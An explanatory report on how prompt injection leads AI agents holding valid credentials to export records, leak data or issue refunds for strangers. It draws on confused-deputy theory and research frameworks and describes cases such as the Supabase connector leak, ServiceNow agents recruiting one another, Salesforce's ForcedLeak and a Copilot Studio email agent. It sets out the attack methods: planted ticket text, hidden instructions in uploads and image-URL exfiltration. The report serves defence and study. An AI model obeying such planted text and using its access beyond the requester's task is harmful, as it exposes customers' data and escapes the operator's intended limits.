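# Prompt-injected agents that misuse valid credentials: record exports, refunds and other permitted but unintended actions

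## How an agent with a valid credential comes to act for a stranger

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out over several steps. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, sort email and update records. To do this work, an agent needs a credential, a key or token that proves to another system that the agent may act there. The work also requires the agent to read tickets, emails and webpages written by strangers.

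Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. When it succeeds against an agent that holds a credential, the agent may fetch another customer's record or pay out a refund. The call passes the access check because the credential allows it, but the action is wrong because of who asked for it, its purpose, or the values used in the call.

The example throughout is an invented online shop with 200,000 customer records and about 1,000 support tickets a day. Its support agent has five tools for reading orders, searching customers, issuing refunds, exporting records and sending replies. The agent reaches the shop's systems through a service account, a credential that belongs to the application itself and covers every customer's data.

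### One ticket from start to finish

An employee (the requester) opens a ticket and asks the agent to deal with it. The agent fetches the ticket, in which a customer complains about a late parcel and gives an order number. Software around the model then joins the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the five tools, the employee's message and the ticket into one text and passes it to the model.

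The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular values. Here it requests the order-reading function with the customer's order number. Ordinary code attaches the credential and sends the call to the order system, which checks the credential and returns the order. The code adds the order to the text and runs the model again. This time the model proposes a reply with the delivery date.

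Now suppose the ticket contains another paragraph, which asks for the whole customer list to be exported and included in the reply. The employee asked only for an answer about a parcel, but if the model follows the added paragraph, its next tool call exports all records. The same code attaches the same credential, and the order system confirms that the credential is genuine and that its holder may export records. The agent puts the file in its reply, and whoever wrote the ticket receives the details of 200,000 people without stealing a key.

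The pattern also makes incidents harder to investigate. In *Otto Support*, an account of a practice system built around support tickets, the security consultancy Bishop Fox points out that when an agent acts with a user's privileges, every entry in the audit log carries that user's name.

### What the credential check covers

Authentication establishes who is making a call, and authorisation determines whether that caller may make it, usually by comparing the call with the credential's scope, the list of actions and data that the credential permits. In the shop, authentication confirms that the call comes from the support agent, and the call passes authorisation because "export records" is in the scope. Someone put it there because staff sometimes need an export.

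Neither step checks the reason for the call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that an ordinary scope, such as permission to send email, does not specify the task or the permitted recipient. The shop's order system therefore cannot tell a manager's monthly export from one that a ticket's author wanted.

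This coarseness did less harm with conventional software, because the program using the credential did a fixed set of things. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, contrasts agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for particular tasks and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task can change during the conversation.

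When an employee presses a button on the shop's internal refund form, the form calls the refund function with an amount from a source that a programmer chose in advance. The agent calls the same function whenever the model's output contains the call. Surapani and colleagues conclude that such output should count only as a proposal, which another part of the system must authorise. In the shop described here, the scope check is the only such authorisation.

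### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. The employee's request and the stranger's paragraph are both part of the same sequence. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that in current models every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and that nothing built into that mechanism separates a command from text the model is meant to work on.

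Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database never interprets a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside a language model there is no data and no instruction to keep apart, "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

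Developers use role tags to show the model where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message begins and which text came from a tool. They also train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's tag from that activity. Then they placed messages from real users inside tool-output tags.

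The text was tagged as tool output, but across four models the classifiers gave it a 76–88% probability of being a user's message and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Its style affected the classification more than its tags did.

The confusion also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a webpage containing a planted command to upload a file, keeping the command the same but varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as a user's message and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not transfer to larger models, which the researchers leave to future work. The mechanism is still the best available explanation of why a labelled ticket can steer an agent. It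 fits the more general judgement of *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but are not a hard security boundary.

The single stream is a design choice, and some researchers are trying other designs. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, with separate streams for the operator's text, the user's text and the model's own output. It found that they resisted injection better, even though they had not been trained on attacks. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a typed, numbered block and trains the model to carry out only the instruction that an explicit call refers to.

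Even a clean separation would not solve the whole problem, because an agent should follow some of the instructions it reads. When a customer writes "please refund this to the card I paid with" in a ticket, the employee wants the agent to act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that users often want agents to take up new instructions during a task, so something has to determine when that is safe. A rule that the agent must ignore every instruction in a ticket would stop the export, but it would also stop most of the agent's useful work.

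### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the requester types it and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads. The term dates from 2022, and early work mostly concerned the direct kind, in which someone at a chat window tries to get round the chatbot's restrictions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They started from the premise that when an application retrieves text and feeds it to a model, anyone who can write that text can send the model instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only the ability to place text in something it is likely to retrieve. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

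They tested this on three targets. The first was a set of mock applications, built mainly on GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. All the tools returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Planted text could steer the model in all three. Some prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked when they came from a web page, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation.

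One of the mock applications resembles the shop case. An email assistant read a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, all of which it had permission to do. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM agents security duality* that once a model has tools, manipulation that used to produce wrong text produces wrong actions.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks without reporting success rates, and the models they used are more than three years old. Their injections against GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. Their description of the route is still relevant, because attackers and researchers have since used it against commercial products.

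### When the requester is the attacker, and when the requester is honest

The shop can deploy its agent in two ways, which discussions of prompt injection often fail to distinguish. In a customer-facing deployment, the requester is the customer, who talks to the agent. In a staff-facing deployment, the requester is an employee, and the customer's ticket is untrusted text, meaning text the agent reads that someone other than the requester or the operator could have written.

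When an agent serves customers, the attacker may be the customer it is serving. Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated this with a fictional medical assistant. A logged-in patient asked for the record under another patient's number, and the assistant supplied it. The developers then added a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient's own record, and the same request failed. But when the patient uploaded a file with hidden text asking for the other record, the assistant supplied it again.

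The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the episode is weak evidence about how easily prompt injection works on current models. Quarkslab identified a fault that a more resistant model would not fix. The tool returned the record for any number it received, without checking that the number belonged to the logged-in patient.

The second attempt also shows that the requester can be the attacker in an indirect injection. The patient uploaded the file that contained the hostile text.

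In the staff-facing deployment, the employee is honest and entitled to what the agent can do. Surapani and colleagues describe a typical case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can identify the agent that called it but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

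### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX.

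The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's licence, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and every new one would require another change to the compiler. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence.

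Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". Its authority to write statistics came from Tymshare and its authority to write debugging output came from the user, but it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and could not give it a capability they did not have.

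A confused deputy, then, is a program with more authority than the party instructing it, led to use that authority for that party. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) puts this formally. Let U be the user, D the deputy and (o, r) a right r over an object o. The deputy is confused when four conditions hold:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the right.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
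4. D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

The customer-facing agent fits this description exactly, with the customer as U and another customer's record as o. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of the same case, in which a user asks an agent for all employees' salaries that the agent is allowed to see but the user is not.

The staff-facing agent fits less well. If U is the employee, the first condition fails, because the employee may export records. If U is the author of the ticket, the first two conditions hold, but the third holds only if writing a ticket counts as sending the agent a request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines U as the authenticated user who started the task, which excludes this case. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any agent that is steered by injected content toward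 an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." As *Silent Egress* (2026) explains, the doubt in the classical case is over which party the deputy serves, while in the agent's case it is over what that party meant.

A delegated credential limited to what one user may do prevents a customer-facing agent from accessing other customers' records. A staff-facing agent with an employee's rights can still export those records, because the employee is allowed to.

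Much of Hardy's account applies to the shop. One program acts with authority from two sources, and the access check depends only on which program makes the request. The fault can also appear without any change to the agent's code, when someone adds "export records" to its scope.

The compiler, however, was fixed code. Its user controlled only a file name, in an operation that the programmers had chosen. With enough patience, the programmers could have found every line that opened a file and tied each to the right authority. In an agent, the stranger's text can influence which operation runs as well as its values, and no line of code marks where that happens. Surapani and colleagues add that the model's choice is probabilistic, so the same ticket may lead to an export on one run and a polite reply on the next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk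 an operator can reduce but not remove.

That verdict applies to the model, which is only part of the agent. The refund and export functions, and the code that attaches the credential, are still fixed programs like those Hardy described. Programmers can inspect them and bind each call to a particular person's authority, as Tymshare's engineers could with the compiler.

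## The difference between an allowed action and an authorised purpose

The shop's service account is scoped to all five tools and every customer, so the access check allows every call the agent can make. Whether a call is acceptable also depends on who the agent is serving, what that person asked for and where the values in the call came from, none of which the call itself contains.

### Three ways a permitted call can be wrong

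A permitted call has the wrong requester when the person the agent is serving has no right to the action. It has the wrong purpose when that person has the right but did not ask for it to be done. It has the wrong values when the person asked for that kind of action but someone else supplied its amount, target or destination.

The table applies these definitions to six calls. The same manager, who may export records, makes the requests in the first two rows.

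| Situation | Call | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asks for the monthly customer export | Export all records | Legitimate |
| The manager asks for an answer to a ticket about a late parcel, and text in the ticket asks for the customer list | Export all records | Wrong purpose |
| A customer talking to the agent asks about another customer's order | Read order 5120 | Wrong requester |
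| An employee asks what happened to the order in a ticket, and the ticket's author has given another customer's order number | Read order 5120 | Wrong values |
| An employee asks for a summary of a ticket, and text in the ticket asks for a refund | Refund $90 on order 4417 to the original card | Wrong purpose |
| An employee asks for a refund on order 4417, and text in the ticket names a card that did not pay for it | Refund $90 on order 4417 to the new card | Wrong values |

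The two exports use the same credential, function and values, so a check based only on those must allow both or refuse both. The two reads of order 5120 are also identical, but each is wrong for a different reason. In one, the customer has no right to see the order. In the other, the employee has that right, but the ticket's author chose which order the agent would read.

Wrong values are harder to identify, because an agent has to take some values from untrusted text, such as the order number in almost every ticket. *PROVISO* (2026) proposes that trusted text, such as the user's instruction, must authorise the operation and its target, while outside text may supply other values but may not change the objective. In one of its examples, outside text supports the amount but no trusted source authorises the recipient, so the agent should not proceed. Under this rule, a ticket could tell the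 shop's agent how many items arrived broken, but not which card should receive the refund. The order number would also need a trusted source, such as the account from which the customer opened the ticket.

Whether a call has the wrong purpose or only the wrong values depends on the request. An employee who says "summarise this ticket" has not asked for a refund, but one who says "deal with this ticket" has arguably asked for whatever the shop would normally do, which may include a refund. The broader the request, the fewer calls count as having the wrong purpose, and the more a call's authorisation depends on the values in it.

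### What a complete check would need to know

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* sets out what a check would need in order to tell the two exports apart. It treats security as a relation between an action and the context in which the agent takes it. That execution context has six parts:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S_auth, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of the agent's earlier actions and their results, M is the agent's memory, and E is the state of the systems around it. S_auth is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, such as a logged-in employee. G is a permission graph containing a set R of links, each of which means that one source may access or influence another. In the two exports, the manager's identity and permissions are the same but the prompt differs.

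An action is secure in its context if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Task alignment: the user's objective o₀ belongs to the set O of objectives the agent may pursue, and the agent's actions so far serve it (o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr = 1).
2. Action alignment: this particular action serves the objective (H_a = 1).
3. Source authorisation: every source whose text acted as an instruction is authenticated, or the action serves the objective anyway (s ∈ S_auth or H_a = 1).
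4. Data isolation: the permission graph allows information to flow from each of its sources to each destination ((s, s′) ∈ R).

The monthly export meets all four. The export that the ticket prompted fails action alignment because a customer list does not help answer a question about a parcel. It fails source authorisation because the instruction came from an outside document. Sending the file in the reply also fails data isolation because the graph has no link from other customers' records to the ticket's author.

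The formula handles wrong values less well. Its source condition accepts any action that serves the objective, but the action condition already requires every action to do so, so the source condition can never fail alone. In the framework's own example, a cooking assistant is told to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website specifies which payment card to use. The framework classes this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user may choose the card. Yet the combined formula appears to count the purchase as secure. Data isolation may not stop it either, because the website also supplies the list of ingredients, and the graph has to permit that flow. The shop's refund to a new card has the same problem. A check can catch it only by examining the source of the card number separately, as *PROVISO* does for recipients.

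The framework's conditions rely on five functions, called oracles, that specify the information a perfect check would have. The conditions don't assume that such a check can be built.

| Oracle | What it would establish | Why real systems only approximate it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction attribution (I) | Which inputs acted as instructions for this action | It requires tracing causes inside a neural network, and current methods give only coarse answers |
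| Source attribution (L) | Where each input came from | It requires tracking information through a neural network |
| Prompt objective (H_p) | What the user's prompt asks for | Everyday language leaves room for interpretation |
| Trajectory judgement (H_Tr) | Whether the actions so far serve that objective | Another language model can judge this, but not consistently, and an attacker may mislead it |
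| Action judgement (H_a) | Whether this action serves that objective | The same difficulty applies to each individual action |

Ordinary code can record exactly which customer opened a ticket, but tracing sources becomes difficult once the model has combined the ticket with other text and written something new. Instruction attribution is also difficult because the framework counts an input as an instruction if it caused the action, while influence comes in degrees. A ticket might make an export slightly more likely without being its sole cause. Asking the model which instructions it followed does not settle this, because its answer may be a rationalisation.

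Even perfect oracles would leave gaps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open that folder to everyone. Each step could serve the user's task, but together they expose the file. The framework draws on 87 papers, and its four conditions cover the attacks documented there, but the researchers do not claim the conditions are complete. The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user, which leaves out cases where one agent passes a task to another.

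In the framework, an agent is a confused deputy only when the user lacks the permission, so the term covers only the wrong-requester mismatch. An agent that uses a permission in a way the task does not call for is committing "capability misuse". Surapani and colleagues, by contrast, describe prompt injection generally as a confused-deputy variant in which untrusted content gains the user's authority, a usage that covers all three mismatches. The difference matters in a security review because a reviewer who tests only whether users can exceed their own permissions may approve a staff-facing agent that instructions in any ticket can steer.

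Surapani and colleagues also suggest keeping two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it may go. A wrong requester shows up in the delegation graph. When the purpose or values are wrong, the delegation graph can look normal, and only the provenance graph shows that a stranger's text prompted the call or supplied its destination.

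### What a scope permits and what a request justifies

Companies give an integration broad scopes so that it can handle many kinds of work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, consider one that is allowed to read, export, create and delete records. Each permission has a legitimate use, but a request to show last month's records does not justify exporting or deleting any. Scopes, which they write describe "what an integration may ever do", do not specify what it should do for a particular request.

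Zhu and Wang therefore derive a temporary, narrower authority from each request, under one rule:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

The rule P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a) means that the authority available for request u can be no more permissive than the authority the company has given application a. A request can therefore remove permissions but never add them. When a shop's manager asks about a late parcel, the session might allow the agent to read only that order and send a reply. If the static authority covers only one customer's orders, that customer can't get extra access by asking for every record, however the agent interprets the request.

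This rule guarantees that the agent cannot exceed its static authority, even if the software misreads the request or an attacker manipulates it, because each call must pass the static check as well as the new one. The rule is less certain to keep the agent within the user's request. That requires an accurate reading of the request, a sound prediction of what each call will do, and a check that no call can bypass. If the software interprets "sort out this customer's records" as permission to export everything, the export goes through because the static limits also allow it.

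The agent's course of action and the conditions for permission can also change while it works, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) identifies as a central difficulty. An employee may ask only where a parcel is, learn that the courier lost it, and then want a refund. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the ticket cannot supply permission for the refund, so the employee has to make a new request.

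### Purpose as a condition of access

The idea that access should depend on purpose is much older than AI agents. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) gave each data item an intended purpose, which specifies the uses its owner allows and prohibits, and each request an access purpose, which is the reason for wanting the data. The purposes form a tree, with general ones such as marketing above specific ones such as marketing by third parties.

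A request complies if its purpose is an allowed purpose or falls under one in the tree, and if that purpose is not prohibited and is not above or below a prohibited one. If a customer allows every use except third-party marketing, a request for administration passes, but a request for marketing in general fails because it would include third-party marketing.

The system also needs to establish the purpose of each request. Byun and colleagues have users state the purpose, then check whether the user's role permits it. For instance, a company could let certain marketing staff use customer data for service updates between 9 am and 5 pm. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, by Byun and Li, adds a clause to the query language of ordinary databases so that a user asks for customer names "for marketing".

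Byun and Li considered three ways to determine purpose, and agents worsen the weaknesses of each. The first, relying on the user's statement alone, "requires complete trust on the users". If the model makes the statement, text that steers the model can also steer the statement. Checking the stated purpose against the user's role helps only partly, because an export labelled "monthly reporting" would pass for a manager whose role includes reporting. The second is to register a purpose for each program, which suits programs that do one thing, but companies want an agent to do many. The third is to infer the purpose from the user's role, the data, the program and the time of day, but Byun and Li expected this to be difficult to do both accurately and efficiently.

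Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. This principle, known as purpose limitation, binds the shop, but it does not set out how the order system should determine the purpose of a particular call.

Legal and business purposes are also broader than the tasks an agent receives. "Customer support" covers all 1,000 of the shop's daily tickets. When the agent reads order 5120 because a ticket's author gave the wrong number, it is still doing customer support. A purpose label that broad could keep support data away from the marketing department, but it could not stop the agent from including one customer's order in a reply to another.

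*DelegateGuard* (2026) adapts purpose-based control to agents that pass tasks to one another. Each permission names the holder, the purpose, the allowed operations, the kinds of data and the places the data may go. A call must satisfy every field, and it fails if any permission in its delegation chain has been revoked. Because purpose is only one of the fields, the design depends less on the purpose being labelled accurately. If the permission for a parcel query allowed only reading one order, a call to export all records would fail the operation check even if the model described its purpose as answering the ticket.

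### Whether this is an ordinary missing check

Preventing an agent from giving a record to the wrong requester requires no new theory. If an agent returns another customer's order, the order function should have checked whose order it was. Quarkslab's medical assistant disclosed another patient's record because its tool accepted any patient number. A programmer could fix the tool by comparing that number with the logged-in patient's. The same check would protect an ordinary website, and it would work however easily the model could be misled.

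The argument fails when the action is allowed but its purpose is wrong. In the second row of the table, a programmer can check whether the manager may export records, and the correct answer is yes. Adding the manager's role, department or location to the check does not help, because these are the same for the legitimate export and a fixed rule gives the same answer for the same inputs. To allow one export and refuse the other, the check needs an input that differs between them, such as the manager's request or the source of the instruction.

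Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount. The authorisation system can confirm that a refund is below the limit, but not whether it needs a manager's approval. They count an attack as successful when the site's access check returns "valid" but the action lies outside what the agent's owner intended. They exclude prompt injection from the attacks their own system defends against, but it fits this definition well. *AC4A* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its access-control system for agents, which can keep actions within the permissions it receives but cannot ensure that the agent takes the correct action. The paper calls access control "necessary but insufficient".

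Wrong values fall between these cases because ordinary code can catch only some of them. A rule that refunds may go only to the card that paid for the order would stop the refund in the last row of the table, and it can be enforced without knowing what the employee intended. Other values have no such rule. If a ticket's author exaggerates the damage and the agent refunds $90 instead of $40, both amounts may be within the price of the order, and the order system has no record of what broke.

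The engineer could reply that the request should become another input to the authorisation check, as Zhu and Wang propose. In that case a check really is missing, but it differs from the check on an order's owner. The order system already stores who owns each order, whereas the limits of a request have to be inferred from everyday language.

### Whether a system can observe purpose

A deeper objection is that software cannot inspect purpose, because it exists in someone's mind. Tschantz, Datta and Wing addressed this problem in their 2012 paper *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. They noted that earlier enforcement methods assumed someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. They instead defined an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

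In their example, a hospital doctor sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor owns. The doctor says this was for diagnosis, but profit is another possible motive. If the hospital's X-ray already made the diagnosis clear and a second examination could not improve it, sending the record was redundant and therefore not for diagnosis. The auditor cannot see the doctor's plan, but can work out which sequences of actions a person pursuing only the permitted purpose might take and compare them with the log.

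This test works well for the shop's injected export, because the agent can still answer the question about the parcel if the export is removed from the log. It works less well for a refund to the wrong card, because removing that refund leaves the employee's request unfulfilled. The auditor would have to define the goal more precisely, as a refund to the right card, to find the problem in the log.

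Zhu and Wang start with expressed intent, the request as the user stated it in a trusted message, rather than what the user privately wants. Inferred intent is the system's interpretation of that request, and authorised intent is the part that static policy permits. The system uses these to produce a short-lived record of what the agent may do. Attachments and tool results may inform the agent's plan, but they cannot add to that record.

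Checking an action against the request is narrower than checking its full purpose, and it works better against prompt injection than against dishonest employees. In the staff-facing shop, the attacker writes the ticket and the employee writes the request, so the check can distinguish what the attacker wants from what the employee asked for. If the manager asks for the customer list in order to sell it, the export matches the request and the check allows it. In the customer-facing shop, the requester may be the attacker, so protection has to come from the static limit on what each customer may see.

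Information may leak even when the request is clear. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intent, which requires the agent's actions to stay within the user's task, from purpose, which it defines more narrowly than this report does. Under that definition, what an agent discloses may depend only on information that its purpose entitles it to use. Suppose the shop lets the agent base refund decisions on an order's date and condition, but the agent also sees a confidential note that a customer is under investigation for fraud, and the note affects its decision. Two customers with identical orders then receive different answers. Each reply looks normal, and the note's influence is visible only when someone compares them.

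Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect a violation of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Their rule compares pairs of runs, and a single run always agrees with itself, so flagging one on its own would be a false alarm. They also asked nine language models to judge constructed cases. The models almost always approved the actions when shown them separately, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together.

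The proof does not apply to the shop's injected export. An export outside the manager's request violates what Pandey and colleagues call intent, and a monitor that knows what the manager asked for can detect that violation from a single run.

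## Documented cases: records, exports, account changes and refunds

Security researchers have repeatedly made agents misuse valid credentials, mostly on test systems with invented data. Confirmed harm is much rarer. The largest public case is the takeover of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool at Meta, but a missing check in ordinary code, rather than a manipulated model, may have caused it. No public report confirms that a company has lost money because injected text led an agent to pay a refund.

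### Tickets that made staff agents copy private records

The closest published match to the shop's injected export is a 2025 demonstration by the AI security company General Analysis. It involved the connector that agents use to query databases on Supabase, a database service for software developers. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools.

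*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a case in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through a service account that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which database rows each user can see. One customer's ticket includes a request for the contents of a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services. The agent reads the table and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can see them.

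The developer was entitled to read the table but had asked only for a list of tickets, so the call had the wrong purpose. The data left through the ticket itself, so a ban on sending email or opening web addresses would not have stopped the leak. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several connectors that together supply private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Here a single connector supplied all three. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from writing to the ticket.

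Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that there had been no reported leak from any customer through the connector. It also objected that row-level security had stayed in force. That is compatible with the demonstration, because the rules still restricted ordinary users while the agent held a credential with higher privileges.

Supabase accepted the main point, however. It had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company's main advice is now never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records a business runs on. A developer testing software can follow that advice by using a copy with invented customers, but a support agent can't, because its job is to answer questions about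 real orders.

Read-only restrictions have also failed in practice. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, reports on tests by TrendAI Research, part of the security company Trend Micro. One test involved a packaged connector for Postgres, a widely used database. The connector was advertised as read-only but contained a bypass that had been publicly disclosed more than a year earlier. The package had more than 100,000 downloads. In January 2026, TrendAI reported the flaw to Docker, which runs the site that distributed the package, and it disappeared from the site shortly afterwards. The download figure does not show how many agents used the package with real data, and Park names no organisation that suffered an attack.

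Another of TrendAI's tests caused damage without any data leaving the system. Text in a support ticket led an agent to encrypt every email address in a customer table with a key that only the attacker held. Blocking exit channels would have prevented the Supabase leak but not this attack, because the attacker needed only write access to the table.

### ServiceNow and the administrator's privileges

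The Supabase demonstration used a service account. A possible fix is to give the agent the rights of the employee it serves instead. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, tested agents that already worked that way. They ran on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings that November.

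Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other users' tickets. This user opened a ticket whose description asked for the text of another, confidential ticket. An administrator then started an agent meant to categorise tickets. That agent recruited a second one, which could create and change records, and together they copied the confidential text into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read it.

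The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, which is the default for ServiceNow's agents. Delegating the administrator's credential gave no protection, because the administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets. The access checks therefore correctly allowed the agents' actions, although the administrator had asked only for a category. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to email record contents to an outside address and give an attacker's account the administrator role.

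The recruitment depended on a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task find one that can. By default, ServiceNow puts agents deployed in the same place into one team and makes each discoverable. Costello writes that most users and even administrators do not know about the components that do this in the background. A company that reviewed only the categorising agent would have seen a tool that reads and summarises tickets.

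ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The company also emailed customers about the risks but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. But ServiceNow quickly fixed another flaw that AppOmni found, which let a stranger impersonate an account holder by knowing only that person's email address.

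The difference is logical, because impersonation defeats an access check, while the ticket attack passed all of them. But a company that counts only broken access checks as vulnerabilities will leave its customers to deal with attacks that use permitted access for the wrong purpose. Costello wants the feature off by default and recommends that privileged tools run only under supervision. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow has not disputed that the agents behave as he described.

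### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

The attacker in the ServiceNow test needed an account, but Salesforce customers faced a similar risk from anyone who could fill in a public form. Many of them use Web-to-Lead, which stores the details that prospective customers submit through a website as sales leads in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. Noma Security found that text in such a submission could steer agents built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, and named the flaw ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

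The text sat in the CRM until an employee asked the agent about that lead. Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak* that the agent then gathered the email addresses of the company's other leads and put them in an image URL in its answer. Requesting the image would send the addresses to whoever ran the server. The employee was entitled to see the leads but had not asked for them, so this was another call made for the wrong purpose.

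Salesforce restricted which outside addresses could receive data. The control worked as written, but its list of approved addresses was out of date. Çelebi (2025), in *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma “ForcedLeak” exploit*, reports that one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, says enforcement began on 8 September. Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, since planted text can remain in a database for months before an agent reads it. The reports describe what attackers could have taken but identify no victim.

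### A Copilot Studio agent that answered anyone's email

The employees in these cases were honest, and the attacker reached the agent through a record, but some agents take requests directly from strangers. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, attacked a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents. Sharbat's team at Zenity, a security company, built the replica after seeing a video in which Microsoft presented the original to show what the platform could do.

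Any email to the agent's inbox triggered the agent. It could read a file listing which employee looked after which account, and it could fill in missing details from a Salesforce CRM before forwarding a customer's request to the right person. Sharbat's first hostile email got the agent to send the whole file to an address he chose. His second got it to send as many CRM records as fitted in one message. No employee had to click or approve anything.

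The agent was serving the stranger who wrote the email, who had no right to the file or the records. The mismatch is therefore the wrong requester, although the attacker's text also chose the destination. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 at a time. At that rate, copying the shop's 200,000 records would take some 2,000 messages, which is two days of its normal ticket traffic. Limiting how many records the agent may read for each ticket would slow such an attack considerably.

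Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Sharbat's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that recognises hostile text, because his original messages no longer reached the agent. He expected differently worded messages to get through.

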